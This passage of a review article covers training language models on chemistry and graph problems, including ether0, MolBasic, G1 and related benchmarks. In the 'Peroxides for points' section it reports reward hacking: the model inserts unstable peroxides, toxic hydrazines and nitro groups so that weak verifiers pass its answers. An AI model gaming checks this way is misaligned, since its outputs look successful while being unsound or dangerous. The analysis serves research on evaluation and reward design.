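GPT-5 shows roughly the reverse pattern. It gave the right formula 80.7% of the time and the right number of bonds 71.5% of the time, but never produced a correct graph in the required format. GPT-5 seems unlikely to have done so well on formulas without some grasp of which atoms were present. Its failure on graphs is probably due at least in part to the unfamiliar format, although the prompt included an example. Writing a graph and answering questions about it are thus separate skills, and anyone who tests only one can badly misjudge a model.

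MolBasic's 94.65% score on writing molecular graphs is also weaker evidence of structural understanding than it appears, because the strings were canonical. On an outside benchmark, the model correctly judged whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule 67% of the time. That beat the three other chemistry models in the comparison, but it is low for a yes-or-no question that a model could answer by comparing the two molecules' graphs if it could derive them reliably.

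MolBasic did better on the CLEANMOL ring-counting test, scoring 97.7%, about ten points above the models Jang and colleagues had trained. None of MolBasic's eight structure tasks was ring counting. However, Wang and colleagues list it among the fine-tuned models and don't say whether it was trained on the CLEANMOL questions, so it is unclear whether the score reflects transfer from other tasks.

### From structure to properties

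After the structure tasks, MolBasic learned to predict seven properties that software can calculate from a molecule's structure. It then learned to modify molecules to raise their LogP, a measure of how much better a compound dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Wang and colleagues call this order a staircase, and they tested it by removing stages. The table shows average errors, where lower is better, and increases in LogP, where higher is better.

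| Training | Error in molecular weight | Error in LogP | Increase in LogP after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 13.98 | 0.28 | 2.27 |
| No worked solutions | 35.67 | 0.53 | 2.05 |
| No structure stage | 42.29 | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| No structure stage, other two mixed together | 122.87 | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| Editing only | – | – | 1.41 |

The structure stage cut the average error in molecular weight to a third, or about 14 units. That is roughly the weight of one carbon atom and two hydrogens, which fits the model's average miscount of 1.2 heavy atoms. Mistakes in reading the molecule thus seem to carry over into the predictions of its properties. The model's errors grew only slightly on molecules whose ring skeletons had not appeared in training, from 13.98 to 15.02 for weight and from 0.28 to 0.30 for LogP.

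But this comparison doesn't account for the effect of extra training, which Jang and colleagues' control was meant to do. The full model had extra training drawn from a pool of about 738,000 structure examples, and the researchers didn't replace it with other training when they left the stage out. Any large set of SMILES exercises might have produced some of the benefit. The properties are also closely related to the structure tasks, since a program can calculate all seven from the graph.

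Wang and colleagues also tested MolBasic on bioactivity, which is further from its training tasks, using four datasets it had not been trained on. With no examples in the prompt, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With four examples, it scored between 0.57 and 0.66, still below all four graph networks trained on each dataset. Learning about molecular structure evidently did not enable the model to predict what molecules do in the body.

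Worked solutions also had a large effect on counting. Without them, accuracy was 16.4% for heavy atoms and 11.2% for bonds. Mixing the property and editing tasks did far more harm than teaching them in order, whereas CLEANMOL's five tasks mostly helped one another. Those five may interfere with one another less because they are all short questions about structure, but neither experiment tested this.

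The editing results also need caution because MolBasic's evaluation rewards any increase in LogP, even though its prompt gives the ideal range for a drug as 0 to 3. In one printed example, the molecule starts at about 3.4, already above that range, and the model adds greasy carbon rings until it reaches 6.3, which counts as a success. The model could pursue a more sensible goal with different training. When Wang and colleagues trained it to improve drug-likeness and ease of synthesis too, both improved and the increase in LogP fell only to 2.10.

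### ether0 and its verifiers

CLEANMOL and MolBasic use SFT. RLVR can also train on questions without a single prepared answer, because software can check a proposed molecule directly. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) gives examples of such checks, including whether a molecule is valid, whether its drug-likeness passes a threshold, and whether it is similar enough to a given compound.

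The largest experiment of this kind covered here is ether0, which Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on 640,730 problems. The problems fall into 375 narrow tasks, and their verifiers vary a good deal in reliability:

| Problem | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
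| Propose a molecule with a given formula | RDKit counts the atoms |
| Predict the product of a reaction | The answer matches the recorded product |
| Find precursors for a molecule | They are for sale, and another model predicts that they give the right product |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Another model estimates the change |
| Choose a molecule by a measured property, such as smell | The choice matches the laboratory result |

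The Molecular Transformer, a specialised reaction predictor, checks the precursors. On a separate test in the same paper, it predicted the right product for only 64.1% of reactions. The precursor questions may be easier for it, but ether0 could still earn a reward for a reaction that would not work.

Narayanan and colleagues began with SFT on 14,021 short worked solutions, condensed from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. They kept solutions with wrong answers because DeepSeek-R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks. This stage was meant only to teach the model a format and some habits of reasoning. They then used GRPO to train seven specialists on related groups of tasks. Next, they trained a single model on 186,010 of the specialists' correct replies, and finally used GRPO to train it on all tasks.

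Each group had only four to six replies, so identical scores were common, and at times up to 90% of groups provided no signal. The researchers therefore kept a store of problems that had recently produced both right and wrong replies, and drew part of each batch from it. In a test on predicting products, over 40% of groups still provided a signal late in training, compared with about 20% without the store.

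They also tried to keep the model from exploiting shortcuts in the questions. They randomized most of the SMILES strings in the data, and for the final round a language model reworded 75% of the problems. Half of the reworded problems contained irrelevant details.

On problems whose answer is a molecule or a reaction, ether0 beat every general and chemistry model in the comparison, as well as the average of four human experts. It needed 46,000 reactions to reach 70% accuracy at predicting products. The Molecular Transformer reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and stayed below 30% when retrained on ether0's smaller set. ether0 had the advantage of starting from a large model already trained on a great deal of text, so these reaction counts don't compare the total data behind each model.

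ether0 did less well on multiple-choice questions about measured properties, scoring 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) reports a small outside test of 75 multiple-choice problems, in which ether0 solved 25 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 24. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that open questions suit RL better because they have many right answers, which gives the model more to explore and less to memorise.

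Written reasoning helped ether0 markedly when it had to build a molecule with a given formula or chemical groups, but made no clear difference when it had to complete a SMILES string or change a molecule's solubility. During training, ether0 also lost its base model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions.

### Peroxides for points

Narayanan and colleagues found that their early scoring rules rewarded absurd molecules. When a question specified the number of oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, groups in which two oxygens are bonded to each other. This worked because an oxygen atom can fit into almost any single bond without changing the number of carbons or hydrogens. For example, ethanol (`CCO`) needs one more oxygen to match the formula C₂H₆O₂. A verifier that only counts atoms accepts both `CCOO`, an unstable peroxide made by adding the oxygen at the end,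 and `OCCO`, the main ingredient of antifreeze, which a chemist would more likely think of.

For solubility, the model added hydrazines, which contain two bonded nitrogens and are often toxic. Hand-written rules, trained models and a standard score for drug-likeness all failed to stop these tricks.

Comparing proposed molecules with known chemistry worked better. The researchers broke real molecules into their rings and into small neighbourhoods, each containing an atom and everything within two bonds of it. They rejected any proposed molecule with a piece that was not in this collection. The check is strict enough that it would reject a sound molecule with a new ring.

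The model still began to overuse nitro groups, which are undesirable in drugs but passed the checks because they are common in real compounds. During the last 50 steps of training, Narayanan and colleagues gave a bonus to correct answers without nitro groups, peroxides and several other unwanted features. Like listing the trains, the model's tricks work on many questions.

The reasoning text also got worse as the scores rose, filling up with invented chemical names and stray characters from other alphabets. The researchers removed samples with Arabic characters before training the combined model, but it started using Cyrillic instead. None of this affected the reward, which depended only on the format and the answer. Filtering out bad reasoning before the last round nevertheless raised test scores by a few percentage points.

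### Rewarding true statements about the molecule

The ether0 reward does not depend on the reasoning, so a correct answer can follow false statements about the molecule. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their program finds each chemical group that a model mentions in its reasoning and marks the mention as fabricated if the group does not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer.

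Chem-R is a newer chemistry model trained with SFT and then with GRPO. When asked to write molecules from descriptions, it got 41% of 3,300 answers exactly right, but about 31% of those right answers came with at least one fabricated group. Fabrications were almost equally common in wrong answers, so rewarding only correct answers does little to discourage them.

The rate of fabricated claims fell from 34.7% in the base model to 22.1% after SFT on worked solutions, and was 22.6% after RL with an outcome reward. Li and colleagues then continued the RL but rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated group. This lowered the rate to 4.3% without reducing performance on the tasks.

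A model could satisfy this rule by saying less about chemical groups. The reasoning stayed about as long as before, which is evidence that this didn't happen, but the model could have replaced those statements with claims the program doesn't check.

True statements in the reasoning also do not necessarily produce the answer. In 669 cases where Chem-R had been right, Li and colleagues replaced a chemical group in its reasoning with a wrong one, and only 5.1% of the answers became wrong. The same change in the question made 41.3% wrong. Fragments of SMILES in the reasoning mattered more. When the reasoning contained part of the target molecule but never the whole, corrupting that part made 11.5% of Chem-R's right answers wrong, compared with 34.6% for the model with the new reward. The second model seems to rely more on the structures it writes down, which is closer to what a process reward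 is supposed to achieve.

A model's reasoning and answer can also disagree when it edits molecules. *Reference-guided Policy Optimization for Molecular Optimization via LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced RePO, which adds known good molecules to RL training. A model trained this way to improve molecular properties also did better than the models it was compared with at structural edits it had not been trained on. But *Active-GRPO* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that the RePO model often described a sensible change and then returned the original molecule or an invalid string.

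### What the strings leave out

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks omit three-dimensional shape. Butane is written `CCCC` whether its chain is stretched out or bent, and MolBasic's list of atoms and bonds would also be the same. Yet a drug has to fit into a pocket of a protein, and whether it fits depends on the shapes it can adopt. SMILES can record handedness, but not the distances between atoms or the angles between bonds.

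Learning to parse molecular strings teaches a model which bonds exist, but not which will break in a reaction. Li and Bian (2026) separated these two kinds of knowledge with *MolLean*, a system that checks a model's steps as it works on a molecule and requires no extra training. A program tracks the molecular graph and rejects impossible steps, such as giving a carbon atom five bonds. The model can then revise its whole plan up to eight times.

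The checks greatly improved a small model, Qwen3-4B, on purely structural edits. Its success rate at adding a chemical group rose from 13.4% to 91.4%. But its accuracy at predicting products rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%, and it never found the right precursors. The larger Qwen3.6-27B improved from 3.0% to 20.8% on precursors, although 88.2% of its final plans passed every check. Some of the answers marked wrong might be workable routes that differ from the recorded one, but a plan can also follow every structural rule and describe a reaction that doesn't happen.

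Laboratory text can also be ambiguous or incomplete. A chemist's notes may refer to "the bromide from Tuesday", leave out the solvent or describe a product that turned out to be impure. A model has to work out which molecule the chemist meant before it can use the structure, and sometimes the notes don't contain enough information to decide. The irrelevant details in ether0's reworded problems are only a mild version of this difficulty, because the rewriting model had to keep every SMILES string and chemical name intact. CLEANMOL and MolBasic give no practice at recognising when there is too little information, since all their questions come with a complete molecule and a definite answer.

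## Training on graph problems

Road maps, friendships and citations between papers can all be represented as graphs, so a general skill with graphs could help a model with many tasks. The best-known attempt to teach this skill is G1, a pair of models that Guo and colleagues released in 2025. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a short phase of SFT, then trained them with GRPO for 300 steps on Erdős, their dataset of the 50 kinds of graph problem described earlier.

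The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on new problems of the same 50 kinds.

| Level | Example | Qwen2.5-7B | After SFT on bare answers | G1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Count the edges | 57.36% | 73.57% | 95.07% |
| Medium | Count the separate pieces | 42.55% | 75.91% | 88.91% |
| Hard | Find a shortest path | 18.87% | 39.12% | 50.44% |
| Challenging | Visit every node exactly once | 3.29% | 10.71% | 23.57% |
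| All 50 kinds | | 32.06% | 51.76% | 66.16% |

G1-7B did about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini (64.90%), and the 3B version scored 59.76%, beating a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (47.16%). The gains are large, but the models had been trained on these tasks.

### New tasks and named nodes

GraphArena is a harder test of transfer. Its problems come from other real networks, and the nodes can have people's names instead of numbers. G1-7B scored 41.10% on it, up from 28.84% for Qwen2.5-7B. Two versions of GraphWiz, an older 7B model fine-tuned from Llama 2 on nine kinds of graph problem, scored below 1%. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphWiz wrongly applies templates from its nine training tasks to other problems. But Llama 2 is a much weaker starting point than Qwen2.5, so comparing GraphWiz with G1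 does not isolate the effect of the training method.

GraphArena is also less unfamiliar to G1 than it looks. Seven of its ten tasks have a close counterpart in Erdős, such as finding a graph's diameter or the common neighbours of two nodes. The other three ask for the largest group of nodes that are all joined to one another, the largest part that two graphs share, and the fewest changes that turn one graph into another. Averaging Guo and colleagues' detailed scores separately for the two groups gives:

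| GraphArena tasks | Qwen2.5-7B | G1-7B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with a counterpart in Erdős | 33.4% | 48.8% | 15.4 |
| Three without one | 18.2% | 23.2% | 5.0 |

The gain on the three new tasks came entirely from small graphs. On larger ones, both models averaged about 2%.

Even practised skills did not always carry over to other problem sets. G1-7B's accuracy at finding shortest paths in Erdős rose from 35% to 70%, but on GraphArena's shortest-distance problems it fell from 70% to 62% on small graphs and from 44% to 35% on larger ones. At least some of what G1 learned about shortest paths was probably specific to the way Erdős presents them.

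Guo and colleagues also trained a 3B model with RL on only the two harder levels. It scored 69.36% on the easy tasks and 70.64% on the medium ones, compared with 45.71% and 30.18% for the original Qwen model. Most of this gain may come from SFT on worked solutions rather than from transfer from hard problems to easier ones. The SFT covered every kind of task and had already brought the 3B model to 65.57% and 67.64%. The hard-task model's name in the training settings suggests that it started from the SFT model. If so, RL on hard problems added only three to four points on the easier ones.

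### Citations and mathematics

Another test used the Cora and PubMed citation networks. The models had to predict a scientific paper's topic, or whether two papers were linked, from titles and neighbouring papers. The 7B model's reported average rose only from 85.50% to 87.29%, and a plain average of its four scores rises even less, from 85.4% to 86.3%. The 3B model's average rose more, from 65.66% to 75.16%, but SFT alone had already brought it to 75.12%.

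These questions may need little reasoning about graphs. In one printed example, the model must choose which type of diabetes a paper is about. The paper's title contains the words "type 2 diabetes", and every labelled neighbour has the same label.

Guo and colleagues tested transfer beyond graphs on GSM8K (school word problems), 500 problems from MATH (a harder mathematics collection), and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects).

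| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.95% | 62.20% | 38.53% |
| After SFT on worked graph solutions | 75.36% | 56.00% | 34.85% |
| G1-3B, after RL as well | 79.30% | 61.80% | 37.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.27% | 69.80% | 45.75% |
| After SFT on worked graph solutions | 83.85% | 65.80% | 44.79% |
| G1-7B, after RL as well | 87.49% | 71.80% | 48.56% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on graph solutions lowered every score, and RL on graph problems alone then recovered most of the loss. The 7B model ended slightly above its starting point and the 3B model slightly below. The 7B model's gain on MATH was ten problems out of 500, which could be chance. The recovery is more convincing because it appears in all six comparisons. Guo and colleagues suggest that SFT memorises patterns while RL teaches more general skills. SFT may also have shifted the models towards another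 model's writing style, and RL, which trains a model on its own replies, may have let them shift back.

The 7B figures for SFT are uncertain because the two models may have had the same kind of training. On nearly every Erdős task, the 7B model listed as trained on worked solutions scored within a few points of the one trained on bare answers. When the task was to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a whole graph, both 7B models scored 65%, whereas the 3B models scored 17% with worked solutions and 62% with bare answers. If both 7B models were trained the same way, bare answers caused the losses in the lower half of the table.

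### Choosing an easier algorithm

Guo and colleagues examined how the 3B models solved shortest-path problems before and after training. The original Qwen model sometimes used breadth-first search, which visits the start node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the target. Sometimes it used Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps a table of the shortest distance found so far to each node and repeatedly extends paths from the nearest unfinished node. At other times it simply traced a plausible route.

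Dijkstra's algorithm is the right choice when edges have different lengths, but Qwen was least accurate when using it. Writing the algorithm out in text requires correctly updating its table of distances many times. In one example, Qwen wrote that node 4 had no edges when it was joined to node 7.

After RL, the models mostly stopped using Dijkstra's algorithm. The version trained without SFT checked neighbours and adjusted its route as it went, while G1-3B mostly wrote out a tidy breadth-first search. RL had made the model more likely to use methods it could already carry out reliably, as expected from training that reinforces a model's own successful replies. The change is therefore little evidence that the model learned a new algorithm.

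The change also has a drawback. On the six-node graph used earlier to compare rewards, a breadth-first search that ignores lengths reaches node 6 by the route 1–2–4–6, of length 12, and misses the shortest route, of length 11. A model can also do well on Erdős without writing out a search. After SFT on answers alone, the 3B model found 74% of the shortest paths, compared with 62% for G1-3B.

### Renumbered, reordered and larger graphs

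*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) later tested G1 on the Erdős test graphs with the nodes randomly renumbered, which leaves the problems themselves unchanged. The renumbering hurt G1's performance more than that of the Qwen models it was trained from.

They traced part of the loss to a clue in the data. One task gives a graph whose nodes fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, and asks for the largest set of edges in which no two share a node. In Erdős, the nodes in the first group always have the lowest numbers, so a model can tell the groups apart without looking at the edges. G1-7B's accuracy on this task had risen from 12% to 87%, but it fell when the new numbers mixed the groups.

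The order of the edges contains a clue as well. Herbst and colleagues note that Erdős lists them in the order of a breadth-first search from node 1. One kind of Erdős problem asks the model to write out a breadth-first search, and in one of Guo and colleagues' samples the search starts from that same node. Suppose the graph were:

(1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 5)

The correct answer is (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (4, 5). A model can produce it by going down the list and copying each edge that leads to a new node, though the shortcut is this simple only when the search starts at node 1. G1-7B scored 98% on this kind of problem, up from 12%.

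Shuffling the edges lowered G1's accuracy more than the other models'. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the renumbering result, because shuffling also makes it harder to search the graph without a shortcut. The model has to scan the whole edge list to find one node's neighbours.

G1 was also more sensitive to how the edge list was written. Its accuracy on a task typically varied by about 10.5 points across four formats, compared with 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, although one format accounted for most of the difference. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model with no special graph training, scored 88% in three of the four formats. Training on Erdős may therefore matter less for large reasoning models, which can already solve most of its problems.

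Herbst and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks about quantities calculated from a graph's matrix of connections. G1-7B beat Qwen2.5-7B on only seven. Its clearest gains were on the hardest tasks, but even there it did no better than a program that always gives the average answer.

In *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026) confirmed the weakness. When they both renumbered the nodes and shuffled the edges, G1-7B lost 15 points. Its performance also declined steeply on graphs larger than those it had trained on. In their test set, the edge list of a 200-node graph takes up about 4,900 tokens, more than the 4,096 that Guo and colleagues allowed during training. Further training on graphs of up to 440 nodes did not prevent the decline.

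Their remedy, GREG, starts from G1-7B but replaces the edge list with a separate network that feeds the graph's connections directly into the language model. GREG kept its accuracy when the researchers renumbered the nodes, and it could handle graphs of 2,000 nodes, though it became worse at counting edges exactly. This suggests that much of G1's difficulty comes from reading graphs as text.

Stronger models also struggle with large graphs. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports that large reasoning models' accuracy fell below 50% on graphs of more than 120 nodes. The models made mistakes in carrying out the steps, and most of their lengthy self-checking did not correct these errors.

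### Long reasoning from NP-hard problems

G1's gains outside graphs were small. *NPG-Muse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) got larger ones by training on only three kinds of problem, all *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the graphs grow. The first is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through every node. The second asks for the largest group of nodes that are all directly connected to each other, and the third asks for the fewest changes that turn one graph into another. Erdős did not include the second or third.

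The researchers first used SFT on 9,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. These solutions averaged more than 11,000 tokens. They then used GRPO with partial credit. The best possible answer earned 2 points, a valid but worse one up to 0.5, and an invalid one −1. For example, a round trip 25% longer than the shortest earned 0.5 × (1/1.25)² = 0.32 points. A reply also lost a point if it repeated the same passage five times in a row.

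The 7B model's accuracy on these three problems rose from 25.7% to 86.7% on small graphs, and from 1.6% to 28.1% on larger ones that it had not trained on. G1-7B scored 40.0% and 2.0%. Results on other tests depended heavily on the starting model:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, logic and code (seven benchmarks) | 65.6% | 68.0% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
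| Harder mathematics (four benchmarks) | 34.9% | 36.4% | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| Other graph problems, average | 32.9% | 36.2% | 25.2% | 54.4% |
| Other NP-hard graph problems | 15.2% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 32.9% |

About 70% of the 7B model's gain on the first row came from one benchmark of word problems with tables. The model got worse on NP-hard problems outside the training set, even though these were the most similar to the problems it had trained on.

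The 8B model improved on every row, but it started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, while the 7B model started from a version that had. Some of the 8B model's gain may therefore come from learning to answer questions in an orderly way, which many kinds of training data could teach.

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the length and style of the models' reasoning. They argue that NP-hard problems force a model to try possibilities, check them and backtrack, which also helps on other tasks. After training, the 7B model's replies to hard mathematics problems were 4.4 times as long as before, and the 8B model's were 2.5 times as long. The researchers also found more checking and backtracking on the tasks they examined.

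Results from the separate training stages partly support this account. SFT alone raised the 8B model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 11.5% to 30.6%. RL then shortened the replies and lowered the score to 23.6%. On the much easier GSM8K, SFT led to long, repetitive answers and lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 82.9%, and RL then raised it to 93.3%. Long reasoning thus seems to improve accuracy on hard problems but reduce it on easy ones.

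These results do not show that graph problems were essential. The models learned long reasoning by imitating QwQ-32B, and the researchers did not compare training on these solutions with training on equally long solutions to other kinds of problem. That comparison would show whether graph problems contributed anything beyond a ready supply of long, checkable solutions.

### Should the model write code instead?

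Hu and colleagues object that this kind of training has the wrong aim. A model that works through a graph algorithm in text must track hundreds of small steps, and one slip can spoil the answer. They instead had GPT-4o-mini design an algorithm and write a program to run it. Its accuracy on GraphArena rose from 35.1% to 97.5%, and on the larger travelling salesman problems, with up to 20 nodes, from 0% to 95.2%.

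Newer results support them. Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced GraphGym, a set of 202 tasks that models can answer either in text or with code. These are average accuracies across six model families:

| Nodes | Text | Code, graph in the prompt | Code, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
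| 100 | 38.8% | 52.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 46.3% |

Code has a large advantage on big graphs only when the program can read the graph from a file. When the graph is in the prompt, the model still has to extract it from the text, and on average the models did this correctly only 54.5% of the time.

The reply to Hu and colleagues is that carrying out algorithms in text is only a means to better reasoning elsewhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues, for example, value NP-hard problems as a source of training data that needs no human curation. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence for transfer. So far, that evidence consists of G1's small gains in mathematics and NPG-Muse's larger gains, which were measured with weaker controls.

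Models could be trained to design algorithms. Hu and colleagues collected 239 graph problems from programming competitions, most of which need more than a standard library function. Their method solved only 33.7% of the test cases, and stronger reasoning models did better at the design step. This suggests there is room for training to help.

Training on code can also cause overfitting. GCoder, a model trained to write programs for graph problems, did worse on GraphGym than the Llama model it was based on.

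Results were more encouraging in *GraphDancer* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used RL to teach models to query a graph with four functions, such as one that lists a node's neighbours. The training questions were about academic and biomedical graphs. On new questions about those graphs, the trained 14B model scored 62.6%, while the same base model scored 50.5% with a prompting method and no extra training. On graphs about shopping, literature and law, which were not used in training, the average score rose from 53.5% to 57.3%, mostly because of gains on the legal questions.

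## Transfer to text whose structure is not spelled out

The graph problems described so far either listed every edge or let the model look edges up. In text with hidden structure, such as a recipe or a biography, the model has to find the relations itself. Three studies trained models only on generated problems and tested them on ordinary questions or plans. Two, by the same team, used graph problems and found little overall benefit. The third used invented people, arithmetic and logic puzzles, and found clear gains.

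### Five steps away from the training data

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built NLGift, a benchmark of 33,000 generated graph problems and 4,000 ordinary questions. They used SFT to train two models that are now long out of date, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. The training problems asked whether two nodes are connected, what the shortest path is, how to order the nodes so that every edge points forwards, and how much can flow through a network at once. The tests then moved away from the training data in five steps:

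| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | Train on numbered nodes, test on friendships |
| Numbers | Train on edge lengths from 1 to 10, test on 11 to 100 |
| Shape of the graph | Train on small graphs, test on large ones |
| Kind of problem | Train on shortest paths, test on ordering |
| Real task | Train on graph problems, test on ordinary questions |

Zhang and colleagues set two standards for success. *Significant transfer* means that the trained model beats the untrained one on the new data by more than chance would plausibly explain (p < 0.01). *Strong recovery* compares this gain with the gain from training on the new kind of data directly:

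share recovered = (accuracy after training on other data − untrained accuracy)/(accuracy after training on the same kind of data − untrained accuracy)

Strong recovery requires the share recovered to be at least 0.8. For example, Llama-2 found 2.4% of shortest paths in large graphs before training, 20.8% after training on small graphs, and 33.6% after training on large ones. The share recovered is (20.8 − 2.4)/(33.6 − 2.4) = 0.59, which counts as significant transfer but not as strong recovery.

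When only the wording, the numbers or the shape of the graph changed, the models met the lower standard in 75% of settings and the higher one in 35%. When the kind of problem changed, they met the lower standard in 33% of settings and never met the higher one. Training sometimes reduced accuracy on other problems. Llama-2's accuracy at ordering nodes, for instance, fell from 14.8% to 9.4% after training on shortest paths.

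The real tasks came from four datasets. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts. In Knowledge Crosswords, the model fills gaps in a set of linked facts. In ExplaGraphs, it decides whether an argument supports or opposes a belief. In Proscript, it puts the steps of an everyday activity in order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

Training on graphs produced a significant gain in one of the 16 settings (6%) and lowered the score in 11 (69%). The settings combined two models, four datasets and two mixtures of training problems. Scores fell by an average of 12.5% even on Proscript, which closely resembles the ordering problem in the training data.

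These results count against one kind of training, SFT on at most 1,000 examples whose solutions followed hand-written patterns. Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Of the three remedies they tested, DPO did best on two of the four real tasks.

DPO also had the highest average share recovered on graphs of different sizes, 1.68, but its accuracy there averaged only 4.7%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary SFT. The share recovered is a ratio of two gains, so it can be high even when both are tiny.

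### Reinforcement learning on two graph problems

Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 500 connectivity problems and 500 shortest-path problems, with the outcome and process rewards described earlier. They reasoned that asking whether two ideas are related is like asking whether two nodes are connected, and that finding the facts that link two people is like finding a path.

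The evaluation covered eight task settings: the four datasets from NLGift, two versions of the factual question set WikiDYK, and two versions of the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld. In one version of Blocksworld the model writes a plan, and in the other it checks one.

On new graph problems, RL worked much better with a process reward than with an outcome reward. Llama's accuracy was 23.2% before training and 73.8% after SFT. Adding GRPO with a process reward raised it to 93.5%, while adding GRPO with an outcome reward lowered it to 59.2%. Qwen scored 96.7% after SFT and GRPO with the process reward, and 80.5% with the outcome reward.

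The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 12.9% over the baselines on the real tasks, and significant improvements on five of the eight settings. The count of five is generous, because a setting qualified if at least one form of RL or DPO improved it significantly. With six forms for each of two models, every setting had 12 chances to qualify.

### How a loss of accuracy became a 36.5% gain

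The average is more misleading. For Llama with SFT followed by process-rewarded GRPO, the paper reports a mean improvement of 36.5%. These are the scores behind it:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 72.2% | 65.8% | −6.4 | −8.9% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 50.8% | 37.7% | −13.1 | −25.8% |
| WikiDYK, reliability | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
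| WikiDYK, factual | 29.7% | 31.9% | +2.2 | +7.4% |
| ExplaGraphs | 83.2% | 70.0% | −13.2 | −15.9% |
| Proscript | 55.4% | 37.3% | −18.1 | −32.7% |
| Blocksworld, writing a plan | 7.4% | 37.0% | +29.6 | +400.0% |
| Blocksworld, checking a plan | 56.2% | 38.0% | −18.2 | −32.4% |

The Proscript figures are the share of ordering constraints that the model satisfied, and the others are accuracies. The paper averages the last column:

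(−8.9 − 25.8 + 0.0 + 7.4 − 15.9 − 32.7 + 400.0 − 32.4)/8 = +36.5%

Averaging the changes in points gives the opposite result:

(−6.4 − 13.1 + 0.0 + 2.2 − 13.2 − 18.1 + 29.6 − 18.2)/8 = −4.65 points

The model got worse on five tests, stayed level on one and improved on two. The test of writing Blocksworld plans dominates the average relative change because the model started at 7.4%, so a rise of 29.6 points counts as a 400% increase. Without that test, the average change is −15.5% in relative terms and −9.5 in points.

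Recalculating the other averages from the paper's scores nearly reverses the ranking of the methods for Llama:

| Training | Llama, reported | Llama, in points | Qwen, reported | Qwen, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +6.5% | −4.9 | +10.6% | −1.5 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | +5.6% | +1.4 | −0.7% | −0.6 |
| GRPO, process reward | +16.3% | +0.7 | −0.4% | +0.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO, outcome reward | +36.7% | −1.7 | +6.2% | −1.6 |
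| SFT, then GRPO, process reward | +36.5% | −4.7 | +2.0% | −4.3 |

Every version that included SFT lowered the mean score, including the DPO versions, which the table omits. GRPO alone barely changed it. This resembles G1's results in mathematics, where SFT on worked graph solutions hurt performance and RL recovered most of the loss.

The process reward did not keep its advantage on the real tasks. After SFT, both models scored about three points lower with the process reward than with the outcome reward. Without SFT, the process reward was slightly better for Qwen and slightly worse for Llama.

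### What did improve

The clearest gains were on Blocksworld, where each legal move is a step along a path. SFT alone raised Qwen's accuracy at writing plans from 11.4% to 22.6% and at checking them from 45.0% to 70.6%. Process-rewarded GRPO without SFT raised Llama's accuracy at checking plans from 56.2% to 72.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the new task is structured like the training problems.

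Other gains are harder to explain. Outcome-rewarded GRPO without SFT raised Llama's score on the factual WikiDYK questions from 29.7% to 59.3%, but lowered Qwen's from 43.1% to 37.4%. Llama cannot have learned any facts about the world from problems about numbered nodes, so the training probably changed how it answered.

The researchers also trained Qwen with SFT on 300, 1,200 or 6,000 questions from six of the real datasets, then with GRPO on graph problems. Only 6 of the 18 resulting scores improved, none of them significantly.

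To see where the reasoning failed, the researchers broke StrategyQA questions into single steps and asked Qwen each step separately. Even when Qwen got the steps right, it got the whole question wrong 25% to 46% of the time, depending on its training. At least half of its correct final answers came with at least one wrong step. Some of these must be lucky guesses, since the answer is always yes or no, but Knowledge Crosswords showed the same pattern. A correct answer on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model followed the intended chain of facts.

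### Invented people, arithmetic and liars

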